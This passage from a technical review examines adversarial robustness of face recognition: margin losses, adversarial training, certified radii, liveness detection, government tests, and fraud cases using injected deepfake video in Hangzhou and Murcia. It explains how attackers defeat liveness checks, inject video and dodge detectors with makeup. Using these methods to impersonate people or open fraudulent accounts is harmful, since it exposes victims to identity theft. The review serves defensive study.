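| BoundStyle, size 1, LFW | 91.7% (88–95) | 94.0% (91–97) | 94.4% (91–97) |
| BoundStyle, size 1, VGG-Face | 78.8% (72–85) | 75.6% (69–82) | 80.8% (74–87) |
| BoundStyle, size 3, LFW | 50.2% (44–57) | 52.2% (45–59) | 45.0% (38–52) |
| BoundStyle, size 3, VGG-Face | 38.5% (31–46) | 40.8% (33–49) | 34.4% (27–42) |
| DiffPrivate, size 5, LFW | 53.7% (47–60) | 44.9% (38–52) | 38.4% (32–45) |
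| DiffPrivate, size 5, VGG-Face | 21.9% (16–28) | 20.0% (14–26) | 20.0% (14–26) |

The two intervals for ArcFace under BoundStyle on LFW come from the standard formula for a proportion, applied to 216 pairs, and the other intervals are the team's own.

With BoundStyle, the intervals overlap in every row, so the test shows no clear difference between the three. The only clear difference is under DiffPrivate at size 5 on LFW, where ArcFace matched 15 percentage points fewer pairs than the baseline. ArcFace did worse than the baseline in 15 of the 20 combinations of attack, size and photographs tested. These combinations are not independent, because they share the same pairs of photographs, and one clear difference among 20 may be partly due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that ArcFace helps.

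Shapira and colleagues don't say which loss trained their baseline, so their comparison may not test margins at all. They took their starting parameters from *FaceX-Zoo* (2021), a public toolbox that offers a range of softmax-style losses. One of these is MV-Softmax, which gives extra weight to photographs that the network misclassifies and usually also includes a margin. *A Comparative Analysis of the Face Recognition Methods in Video Surveillance Scenarios* (2022) used the same toolbox to compare losses, including MV-Softmax, on MobileFaceNet. The baseline may therefore have had a margin too, in which case the table compares three margin-based losses. Shapira and colleagues also tested only dodging, so their results can't confirm or refute RobFR's result on impersonation.

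A search found no test newer than RobFR that attacks networks with the same backbone but different losses. Such comparisons are routine for clean accuracy. Zheng, for example, trained one ResNet50 design with four margin-based losses under the same configuration, on each of three training sets, but did not attack the resulting networks. Adding plain softmax to a set like that and running standard attacks on it would do much to answer the question. The experiment would need several training runs per loss, because AM-Softmax and CosFace gave such different results in RobFR. It would also need to compare the networks at a common false accept rate instead of a threshold tuned for each one. Reporting the angles between matching and non-matching pairs would show how much of any difference came from g and how much from L.

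## Training and certifying models to resist attack

Adversarial training adds a term for altered photographs, which the ArcFace loss lacks. During training, developers alter each photograph to fool the network, then train the network on the altered version with its correct label. Adversarial training was the most effective defence in the RobFR benchmark, but the resulting networks made far more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

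### One step of adversarial training

Yang and colleagues write the aim for face recognition as

min over ω, W of the average over i of [ max over δ_i of L( f(x_i + δ_i), y_i, W ) ], with ‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ω stands for the network's parameters, W for the identity centres and y_i for the correct identity of photograph x_i. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the result.

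In their experiments, the attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255, or eight levels. For each batch of photographs, the software computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moved every colour value one level in the direction that raised the loss. It did this nine times, bringing any value that had moved more than eight levels from the original back to that limit. It then updated the parameters once to lower the loss on the attacked batch. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. An update therefore takes ten forward and backward passes instead of the usual one, and training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

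The ArcFace formula shows what attacks add to training. Suppose s = 64, m = 0.5, 10,000 other centres lie at 90°, and a photograph lies 35° from its own centre. Its loss is about 0.000000005, so ordinary training has almost no further effect on it. If an attack can turn the embedding to 65°, the loss becomes 13.3, and the next update moves the attacked embedding strongly back towards its centre. Training then affects how quickly embeddings turn as the image changes (the L of the g/L argument) as well as where they lie.

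### Robustness bought with accuracy

The next table compares networks from RobFR before and after adversarial training. The last two columns give the median perturbation that BIM needed, measured as the largest change to any colour value, in levels out of 255. Every row assumes that the backbone stayed the same, and the first row also assumes that the benchmark's plain adversarially trained network used softmax.

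| Loss | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% → 91.3% | 1.66 → 10.34 | 1.41 → 10.23 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% → 88.9% | 1.50 → 9.88 | 1.25 → 12.69 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% → 85.0% | 1.41 → 9.88 | 0.92 → 10.64 |
| CosFace | 99.7% → 86.2% | 1.78 → 9.83 | 1.09 → 10.02 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% → 87.7% | 1.72 → 9.89 | 1.25 → 11.42 |

A median of about 10 means that more than half of the pairs withstood the common budget of 8, even though the attacker had full access to the hardened network. But hardening made the networks much less accurate. On the 6,000 pairs of LFW, errors rose from about 24 to about 520 for the softmax network and from about 18 to about 740 for the ArcFace network. LFW is an easy benchmark, and the drop in accuracy would probably be larger at the strict false accept rates that border and payment systems use.

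These figures are weak evidence that ArcFace improves robustness. After adversarial training, impersonation required a 12% larger change on the ArcFace network than on the softmax network, while dodging required a 4% smaller change. A stricter threshold would produce the same pattern. Adding the two medians removes most of the threshold's influence and gives 21.3 for ArcFace, 20.6 for softmax and 19.9 for CosFace. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the sums for ArcFace and softmax are almost equal, at 4.21 and 4.20. The ArcFace network was therefore about as robust as the softmax network, but it made about 40% more errors on clean photographs.

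The protection is also strongest against the kind of change used in training, here one with a cap on each colour value. BIM needed a change six times as large on the hardened softmax network as on the ordinary one, while Carlini–Wagner, which limits the overall size of the change instead, needed one only 2.6 times as large. TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images, raised the Carlini–Wagner median for dodging slightly more than the standard method did, to 2.38 levels compared with 2.06. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.0%.

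### The best case for a margin

Margins look more promising in ordinary image classification. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied face recognition methods to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats and planes. They scaled the embeddings and class centres to length one and subtracted a margin of 0.2 from the cosine for the correct class, as CosFace does.

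They had good reason to expect normalisation to help, because an attack on an ordinary classifier wastes part of each step on changing the embedding's length, which usually doesn't affect the predicted class. Dividing out the length makes the whole step go towards changing the angle. When they attacked an ordinary network with two steps of PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.4% with the usual gradient and to 33.8% with the normalised one. Stronger attacks are also more useful for training, and with the full method, three attack steps per update gave a more robust network than seven steps without it.

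They also tested the components separately, using a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| With normalised embeddings | 86.4% | 54.5% |
| With normalised centres | 87.3% | 53.9% |
| With both normalised | 86.2% | 59.0% |
| With both normalised and a margin of 0.2 | 86.2% | 59.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from normalising both, and the margin adds only 0.4 percentage points. The margin helped more with TRADES, where a value of 0.2 raised accuracy under attack from 60.4% to 62.0%. A larger margin of 0.5 lowered accuracy under attack to 56.3% and clean accuracy from 82.5% to 74.7%.

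Part of the gain was also an artefact of the attack. The standard PGD attack worked on the network's plain output, without the scale and margin used in training. When Pang and colleagues gave the attack the full training loss, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 55.3%, which was 1.3 points above plain adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the method raised one network's accuracy from 31.4% to 39.9%, but that was under the standard attack.

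Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, ran a harder test with AutoAttack, a set of different attacks that need no hand tuning, and the remaining advantage of normalisation and a margin disappeared. On CIFAR-10, adding them lowered the score of plain adversarial training from 51.8% to 51.7% and that of TRADES from 53.1% to 52.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, adding them also lowered both methods' scores slightly.

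Their own method sets the margin to zero. It penalises the angle between an attacked image's embedding and the correct centre, and pushes neighbouring centres apart. The angle penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.0% to 53.1%, while pushing the centres apart had little effect. So pulling embeddings towards their centre can help a little, provided the embeddings come from attacked images. The complete method scored 52.7% on CIFAR-10, just below plain TRADES, but it led on CIFAR-100.

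These results also may not carry over to face recognition. A CIFAR-10 classifier meets the same ten classes in use as in training, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the same class centres that the margin acted on. A face recognition system discards its centres after training and compares two photographs of people who were not in the training data. The hardened CosFace and ArcFace networks in RobFR are a more relevant test, and four of the RobFR researchers had also worked on the CIFAR-10 method. In RobFR, the margins did not clearly improve robustness, and they lowered accuracy on clean images.

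### A margin that applies to attacked faces

A different kind of margin did better on faces. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, kept the ArcFace loss and added a triplet term. For two photographs of different people, a source x_s and a target x_t, the software first finds a small change δ that moves the source's embedding towards the target's. It then adds the penalty

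max( 0, m + ‖f(x_s + δ) − f(x_s)‖² − ‖f(x_s + δ) − f(x_t)‖² ).

The penalty is zero only when the attacked photograph is closer to its original than to the target by at least m. This resembles FaceNet's triplet loss, with the attacked photograph as the anchor. The penalty requires only pairs of different people, not a list of identities, so it suits a system that will be used on people who weren't in its training data.

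Zhong and Deng fine-tuned 50-layer ArcFace networks, usually for no more than three passes through the training set. They then altered each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW to impersonate five chosen people, at a threshold with a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000. The attacker knew the network and could change each colour value by up to ten levels. As a second comparison, Zhong and Deng fine-tuned the networks on the same kind of attacked images without the triplet term.

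| Training set | ArcFace alone | Fine-tuned on attacked images | With the triplet term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 100% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS1M | 100% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

The figures are the shares of impersonation attempts that succeeded. The triplet term roughly halved them on the first two sets but barely changed them on MS1M, which has 85,164 people compared with about 10,000 in each of the others. Fine-tuning the MS1M network on VGGFace2 instead lowered the rate to 19.5%.

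Accuracy on clean photographs changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on LFW, and the triplet version lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points on a benchmark of video faces. These small changes are hard to reconcile with RobFR, where the hardened ArcFace network lost 12 points. One likely reason for the difference is that these networks started from a fully trained model and kept the ordinary loss on clean photographs. The attacks used to test them were also weaker. They changed each pixel value by one level at a time for about 12 steps, with a maximum total change of ten levels, which left little room to correct a bad start. The strict threshold also made impersonation harder, and the tests did not include dodging. I expect a longer attack to succeed more often, perhaps much more often, so the finding that hardening loses little accuracy needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

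### Training against patches and edited faces

Besides faint noise, attackers can add objects such as printed glasses. To counter these, DOA (defence through occlusion attack) trains models on photographs that carry a computed patch in a carefully chosen place. Training on patches doesn't always stop such attacks, and it did little against dodging in Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared trial.

Shapira and colleagues built StyleAT to train models to resist semantic edits. Each training step combines three triplet losses. The first uses clean photographs and preserves ordinary accuracy. The second uses faces edited by a shortened version of the team's own BoundStyle attack, which runs for three steps instead of the usual 30. The third adds pixel noise to the edited faces, because some semantic attacks also leave noise behind. For each pair of photographs of one person, the negative is the most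 similar photograph of someone else in the batch.

They fine-tuned two networks on 52,269 pairs. Each run took about four days on eight GPUs, after about nine GPU-days of preparation. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the ResNet network still matched when the attacker had full access to the network and its defence.

| Attack and photographs | No defence | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
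| None, LFW | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| BoundStyle, size 1, LFW | 93.5% | 94.9% | 97.7% |
| BoundStyle, size 2, LFW | 70.8% | 69.4% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, size 3, LFW | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
| BoundStyle, size 2, VGG-Face | 59.6% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, size 3, VGG-Face | 34.6% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, size 4, LFW | 71.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, size 6, LFW | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% |
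| DiffPrivate, size 6, VGG-Face | 17.4% | 16.1% | 18.1% |

StyleAT helps most against moderate edits and does not reduce performance on clean photographs. It also helps against DiffPrivate, which was not used in its training. The benefit shrinks for the largest edits, and on VGG-Face it almost disappears. DOA made the network slightly more vulnerable to most BoundStyle edits but did nearly as well as StyleAT against DiffPrivate on LFW. This may be because both defences train on computed pixel patterns, and DiffPrivate also adds some of these patterns.

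The failure at size 3 matters less than it seems, since people matched only a third of those pairs. The result at size 2 is a greater concern. StyleAT's network matched 84% of the LFW pairs, while people matched 48% across both sets of photographs, and a network that accepts faces most people would call different might also accept an impostor more readily. The threshold held the false accept rate at 1% for ordinary strangers, but the study tested only dodging, so it doesn't show whether impersonation becomes easier.

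### Filters and purification

Filtering the picture first takes much less computation than retraining the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels. Random resizing and padding shifts the picture by an amount that the attacker can't predict. In RobFR, networks with these filters kept an accuracy of at least 99.4% on unattacked pictures.

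JPEG compression raised the typical change BIM needed to dodge recognition from 0.84 levels on the undefended softmax network to 1.36. But the Carlini–Wagner attack needed only 0.75 levels with compression, compared with 0.78 without it, so small changes that worked still existed and BIM had failed to find them.

Random resizing and padding held up better. To dodge recognition, Carlini–Wagner needed a change of 1.86 levels against this filter, not far below the 2.06 it needed against adversarial training. BIM with a cap on each value, however, needed 4.56 levels against the filter and 10.34 against adversarial training. Yang and colleagues don't state whether they adapted their attacks to the filters. An attacker who knows about the random shifts can average the gradient over many of them, as the makers of the printed glasses did to allow for slipping frames, and would probably need a smaller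 change.

DiffPure goes further than a filter by adding noise to the picture and having a diffusion model restore a clean version, in the hope that the perturbation disappears with the noise. Shapira and colleagues found that it was the best cleaning method against moderate and large DiffPrivate edits, but it lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6 percentage points. BoundStyle makes changes such as an older face or thinner hair, which remain after restoration, so DiffPure had little to remove.

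They tested DiffPuff and six simpler filters only against attackers who computed the edit on the undefended network. They tested StyleAT against both uninformed and informed attackers, and the difference was large. On LFW, with DiffPrivate at size 6, their second hardened network matched 88.9% of pairs when the attacker did not know about the defence and 50.0% when the attacker did. The best filter matched 69.9% against the uninformed attacker, but a fair comparison with the 50.0% would need an attack on the filter itself.

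Pang and colleagues note that most defences have eventually failed against attacks adapted to them. A shared test would make such weaknesses easier to find. The 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics hosted an adversarial attack challenge for face recognition, with common datasets and open-source tools, to encourage work on detecting attacks and limiting their effect.

### What a certificate guarantees

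Every result so far depends on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate instead guarantees that, for a given input, no change smaller than a stated radius can alter the decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to provide such certificates, defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate for a chosen radius. This share is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because the network may also resist changes that it can't certify, while tests with attacks give an upper bound.

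The usual design is a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The network as a whole can't increase it either, so there is no need to calculate its Lipschitz constant after training, a calculation that is impractical for large ordinary networks. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, extended this approach from classifiers to systems that compare the faces of people who weren't in the training data. They proved that the 1-Lipschitz condition is enough to certify these systems too, and derived a certified radius for any given pair of photographs.

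The idea is easy to see with a little geometry. Let z(x) be the network's output before the system scales it to length one. The condition says that

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

Changing the photograph by δ can therefore move the tip of this vector by at most ‖δ‖₂. To turn a vector of length ‖z(x)‖ through an angle g (below 90°), its tip has to move at least ‖z(x)‖ · sin g. If g is the gap between the pair's angle and the threshold, no change smaller than

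‖z(x)‖ · sin g

can alter the decision.

For the 24° gap in the earlier example, the radius is 0.41 when colour values run from 0 to 1 and the vector has length 1. Spread over the 37,632 values of a face crop, this typically changes each value by about half a level out of 255. A vector of length 10 would allow about five levels, and one of length 0.1 about a twentieth of a level.

Paik and colleagues found that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the network's output vector, which face recognition discards. Applying a certified training method to a typical face recognition system gave very small radii, probably because losses such as ArcFace depend only on angles and do not reward long vectors. Multiplying the output by ten would not help, because it would break the 1-Lipschitz condition. The team therefore proposed another training method that achieves larger radii, and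 tested it in a proof-of-concept implementation.

A wide angular margin still helps somewhat here, since a larger g means a larger radius. But the condition limits the effect of real differences between faces as well as the effect of tampering. If photographs of two strangers differ only slightly in their pixels, their vectors must also be close together. This will probably reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat.

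The guarantee also covers only small changes to a given photograph. Glasses that cover 6.5% of the crop and change each colour value there by half its range amount to a typical change of 32 levels over the whole crop, well beyond the radii in the example. The attack by Kim and colleagues uses the target's photograph only to obtain similarity scores, then generates a new face rather than altering a picture. The new face can differ from the target's photograph in nearly every pixel and still produce a nearby embedding. A certificate for the target's photograph does not cover such a face, so even a perfectly certified system could accept it.

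## Liveness checks, injected video and reported fraud

Even a network that no perturbation could fool would accept a sharp photograph of the account holder held up to the camera. The photograph shows the right person, so the high similarity score would be correct. Stopping this kind of fraud requires a second test. 马, 于 and 王 (2026), in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, a report for China National Radio, quote Zhang Xiaohan of Fudan University, who divides face authentication into matching, which checks whether the face belongs to the right person, and liveness detection, which checks whether that person is a living one in front of the camera.

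The face matcher rejects a live stranger, who passes the liveness check, but accepts a photograph of the account holder, which the liveness check rejects. Improving the matcher doesn't help against the photograph and may make things slightly worse, since a network that copes better with blur and glare will also give a higher score to a camera image of a photograph.

### What a liveness check measures

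Some liveness checks examine texture. A printed photo shows printing dots, and a screen produces ripples in the camera image because its pixel grid overlaps with the sensor's grid. Copies also tend to lose the pores and fine shading of skin.

Others measure depth. If a phone moves sideways by a distance t, a point at distance z shifts across the picture by

f · t / z,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the phone moves 2 cm. The tip of a nose 30 cm away shifts by 67 pixels and an ear 42 cm away by 48. On a flat photograph held square to the camera at 30 cm, both shift by 67. Some phones measure depth directly with an infrared projector. A mask has depth of its own, however, and the 3D-printed face pieces of AT3D passed commercial checks.

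Liveness checks can also use light, because skin scatters it differently from paper and a screen emits its own. A phone can flash a random sequence of colours from its display and look for their reflection on the face. Four colours and six flashes give 4,096 possible sequences, so a recording made beforehand will almost certainly show the wrong one. Requests to nod, blink or turn the head similarly rely on a recording being unlikely to match an unpredictable request. Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* explains that suppliers call a check active if the user has to do something or the screen flashes, and passive if it runs in the background.

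Liveness checks that request movements or flash colours work only if an attacker can't produce the right response in time. That was reasonable to assume of recordings, but Zhang Xiaohan says AI-made video can now show a face nodding and opening its mouth, and reproduces coloured reflections well. An employee of a large Chinese bank told 马 and colleagues that the bank therefore doesn't rely on movements alone, and that its software may also check image noise, texture, depth and whether light and shadow are consistent.

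### How testers count the errors

The international standard for presentation attack detection, ISO/IEC 30107, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is

attacks of one kind classified as genuine / all attacks of that kind,

and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is

genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations.

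The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is calculated separately for each kind of attack because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a check is tested with 100 attempts of each kind and accepts no printed photographs, two screens and 30 masks. The average is 10.7%, but an attacker who can obtain a mask has a 30% chance of being accepted. The detectors in the Ghost Attack study had an APCER of at least 90% for plain pictures of a laptop screen, one of the simplest attacks.

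Testers also need a rule for liveness checks that return no answer. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted a missing answer as an error when the user was genuine but not when the user was an attacker, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. This makes sense because a system that returns no answer turns both users away.

APCER measures only the liveness check, but an attacker must also pass the matcher to get into an account. If a photograph of the victim matches 98% of the time and passes the liveness check 2% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 2% of attempts, provided the two outcomes are independent. The same calculation applies to most adversarial attacks in the research literature, because their published success rates cover only the matcher. A pair of glasses that gets past the matcher 90% of the time would succeed in about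 1.8% of attempts if it passed the liveness check as rarely as the photograph. Glasses probably pass more often because a live person is wearing them, which is their main advantage over a photograph.

### What the US government tests found

NIST (2023) tested software designed to detect presentation attacks in ordinary two-dimensional images, without special hardware or any action by the user. DHS has since run broader tests at a facility in Maryland, where it separately examines each step of a remote identity check: validating the identity document, matching a selfie to it and detecting presentation attacks.

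Facephi, a supplier, lists three classes of attack. Class A covers printed photographs and still images on a screen, class B covers paper masks and video playback, and class C covers attacks that need specialised hardware and a significant investment.

The latest liveness results come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested six active and 12 passive systems under anonymous labels. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems accepted few enough attacks to meet DHS's requirement. Only one of the 12 passive systems did, although eight were good enough at letting genuine users through. Three systems show the range among the better performers:

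| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 9 (Paravision) | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Active 5 (Idemia) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Active 2 | 0% | about 6% | met the goal |

Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account and 1,000 of them are attackers using the same mix of attacks as in the test. Paravision's system would let in 17 attackers and reject fewer than 500 genuine applicants. Active 2 would let in no attackers but reject about 5,900 genuine applicants, whom staff would have to check in some other way. Which system is better depends on how much a fraudulent account costs.

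Active 2 is presumably Identy.io's product. The company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), describes the product as the only one of the 18 systems that accepted no attacks. However, a check that stops 300 out of 300 attacks in a test could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

Suppliers' announcements about single classes of attack need careful reading. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, Aware said that its active system blocked every class A and B attack and its passive system blocked every class C attack. But every passive system except Paravision's missed the requirement for stopping attacks, so Aware's must have accepted a fair number of the simpler class A and B attacks while stopping all the sophisticated class C ones.

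The other steps of the identity check gave very different results. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five suppliers met all the goals in the selfie-matching test. However, the median system wrongly matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen ones, so the average false match rate understates the risk from a look-alike. Document validation did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the seven systems met the security target and a different one met the usability goal.

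This ranking matters when deciding where to spend money, because face checks don't stop a fraudster who puts their own photograph on a forged document. The selfie matches the photograph and shows a live person, so the fraudster passes both the matching and liveness checks even though both work correctly.

DHS announced the next round of tests on 21 September 2026. It covers the same three steps and adds the sharing of deepfake data, according to Newsroom America. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the tests will now explicitly target AI-generated faces and documents. The published liveness figures cover objects and screens placed in front of a camera, so they are a poor guide to how well systems detect injected video, which never passes through a camera.

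### Injected video

Because an injection attack bypasses the camera, the image has none of the printing dots, ripples or flat edges that can reveal a presentation attack. A check that detects presentation attacks very well may therefore miss an injection attack completely. Tools for injection attacks are already in circulation. In August, Okunytė (2026) reported on one such toolkit for Android in *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*.

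One defence is to make the capture device trustworthy. 张 (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, slides for the Chinese identity-technology alliance IIFAA, presents secure cameras as an answer to deepfake video injected in real time. The general idea is that a protected chip receives the picture before ordinary software can access it and signs it with a secret key. The chip includes in the signature a fresh random number that the service sends for each session. Changing a single pixel invalidates the signature, and an old recording has the wrong number.

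The signature guarantees only the route the picture took, not what was in front of the camera. An attacker can still point a secure camera at a screen, but the liveness check can then detect the screen. A service that uses only one of these defences leaves an obvious gap that the other would cover.

Many phones can't give this guarantee. Zhang Xiaohan mentions cheap devices and "jailbroken" ones, from which the owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. A shop or bank that wants to serve everybody has to decide what to do about them. If it accepts unsigned pictures from these phones, attackers will use these phones.

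Services can also look for signs of injection in the device, where unexpected software may sit between camera and app, or in the video, whose noise may not resemble that of a real sensor. Zhang Xiaohan points out that a service can hardly run its most elaborate analysis on every request, while an attacker needs to prepare only a few good videos. Wei Jiaqi, a security specialist interviewed by 崔 (2026) in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*, recommends also analysing the user's behaviour, which would let a service reserve that analysis for suspicious requests. Wei also warns against testing only with known attacks, since a detector that does well on last year's generators can miss newer ones.

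The third defence is to require evidence besides the face image, such as the user's phone or a code. If an attacker gets past the face check 2% of the time and can obtain the victim's phone or code 5% of the time, requiring both cuts the success rate to 0.1%, assuming the two are independent. 法治日报's *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026) notes that Chinese rules already forbid using face recognition as the only method where another would serve the same purpose. Kimery's *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (2026) reports that the US federal login service has begun to accept mobile driving licences as part of a wider set of cryptographic and device-based defences. These licences carry a digital signature from the issuer, which is much harder to forge than the look of a plastic card.

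### The Hangzhou judgment

In autumn 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a case in which two people used AI-made videos to get into shopping accounts. They obtained phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details from a foreign social app, made videos of the victims nodding, blinking and shaking their heads, and fed the videos to the shopping platform in place of the camera feed. They sold the victims' delivery addresses and details of what was in their shopping baskets. They also took payment for passing real-name checks on behalf of other people.

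In this public interest civil action, the court held at first instance that the pair had infringed the personal information rights of a large and indefinite number of people. According to 法治日报, they had entered nearly 30 accounts, and the court ordered them to apologise publicly and pay 5,857 yuan, about $800. Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, told 马 and colleagues that such conduct should not be judged by individual losses alone, because nobody can change their face and a broken identity check can lead to stolen accounts and money.

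The reports don't name the platform or the liveness product, so they don't show how good the check was that the pair defeated. The commentary in 法治日报 criticises platforms that use a cheap test of a single movement as their main defence, and others that buy the check from a supplier and don't control the algorithm. Either criticism could apply here, but we can't tell from the court's published account.

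The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 806* describes an earlier investigation by the Hangzhou police, who arrested four suspects in three provinces. The group had turned still photographs into lifelike video to pass face checks on major platforms, sold personal data to fraudsters and reportedly made 200,000 yuan.

### The arrest in Murcia

Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported on 11 August that Spain's National Police had arrested a man in Murcia on suspicion of trying to obtain electronic signature certificates in other people's names. Such a certificate lets its holder sign contracts and deal with public offices online, so an impostor who obtained one could do a great deal of damage.

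Antipov (2026) reports 38 attempts and more than 30 identities in *Дипфейк дал сбой на секунду — и раскрыл мошенника, укравшего 30 личностей*, which links to the Interior Ministry's statement. The suspect applied to a company authorised to issue certificates and used software that altered his face in real time during video calls. On one call the software lagged, his own face appeared for about a second, and the company's staff alerted the police.

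An employee on the call compared the applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document. The case is therefore evidence of how well a deepfake can deceive people, and provides very little evidence about ArcFace or any other matcher. It also suggests that adding a human reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though how much weaker depends on how many of the 38 applications succeeded, which the police have not released. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, classifies the harm as having already happened, which goes beyond what the police figures show.

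The reports don't include enough data to calculate a success rate for either case. The Hangzhou reports give the number of accounts entered but omit the number of failed attempts, and the Spanish reports don't include how many of the reported attempts succeeded.

The Spanish investigation also found more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered to stolen identities. A code sent to a phone as a second factor protects an existing account because the owner registered the number earlier. When someone opens a new account, the code proves only that the applicant controls the number they just supplied.

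### Why recorded crime differs from laboratory attacks

Kilany and Mahfouz sort attacks into physical spoofs, computed perturbations and digitally manipulated faces, and call the perturbations the most dangerous because they target the neural networks that the systems rely on. All three criminal or civil cases above involved digital manipulation, and none of the reports mentions a computed perturbation, patterned glasses or any other adversarial accessory. The dating-app demonstration by Kim and colleagues comes closest to fraud with a computed attack, but they used their own selfies and impersonated nobody.

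Three cases can't establish that no criminal has ever used such a method, but they fit the simple explanation that account thieves don't need one. The victim's photograph already satisfies the matcher, so the remaining obstacle is the liveness check, which an animated photograph is made to pass. 马 and colleagues report that this work once took a professional team and now takes open-source tools and a phone.

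Difficulty probably matters too, but less. Researchers have unlocked phones and fooled commercial services without access to their internal workings, so a determined group could presumably do the same. But it would have little reason to try while video is easier.

The record can't rule out underreporting as the explanation. A successful impersonation appears in the log as an ordinary match, and the police may learn of it only when a victim complains. Even then, an investigator might have no reason to check the uploaded picture for a faint computed pattern. A one-second software fault exposed the Spanish suspect after dozens of attempts.

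The lack of recorded cases is fair evidence that computed attacks are rare in account fraud, because customers notice stolen money and complain, which eventually exposes a good share of the fraud. It is very weak evidence about dodging, because when a watchlist camera fails to recognise somebody in a patterned mask or a hat with a sticker, there is no alert, no victim and usually no report.

The methods used in account fraud could also change if trusted cameras become common. Injected video would stop working, and impostors would have to appear in front of a real camera again. They would then need something that both looks alive and matches the victim, and a printed piece worn on a living face looks more alive than any screen. Many liveness checks are neural networks, so attackers might also start computing perturbations against the check instead of the matcher.

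## Hiding from surveillance, and the law

A dodging attack works the same way for a fugitive avoiding arrest and for a protester who doesn't want to end up in a police file, but people can intervene at different points. Wei and colleagues describe the choice of where to intervene as a choice of whom to trust. Paint or a mask prevents an identifiable picture from existing, and a modified camera stops one from leaving the device, but photo-editing software has to start from an identifiable original. Someone walking past a police camera can change only their own appearance, while someone sharing holiday pictures can also edit the files before posting them.

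### Makeup against the face detector

In a 2010 master's thesis, the artist Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a style of makeup and hair that stops a detector from finding the face at all. The usual detector of the time, Viola–Jones, slides a window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. In most photographs, the eyes are darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. The detector makes many such comparisons in stages and drops any window that fails a stage.

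Suppose one comparison requires the cheeks to be at least 20 levels brighter than the eyes. A bare face with cheeks at 130 and eyes at 80 passes easily. If the wearer paints the cheeks to darken them to 70, the difference becomes −10, which counts against the window being classified as a face. Harvey's designs disrupt several comparisons at once, with dark and light patches on the cheeks, hair across the bridge of the nose and deliberate asymmetry.

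*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, lists no test of CV Dazzle on a deployed system, so there is no success rate to compare with those of later tools. CV Dazzle's 2010 designs probably do little now. Current detectors are deep networks trained on many faces that are partly covered or wearing makeup, and two of them easily found the faces behind Privacy Visor, the infrared glasses from the same period. Borsukiewicz and colleagues aim their painted stripes at the recognition network instead of the detector.

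Fooling the detector does have the advantage that the system returns no match, so no bystander gets blamed for a wrong one. Wenger and colleagues warn that tools that cause misidentification could get an innocent person arrested in the user's place. The risk is greatest in searches without a threshold, where an officer always gets a list of names.

### Fawkes and the poisoned photograph

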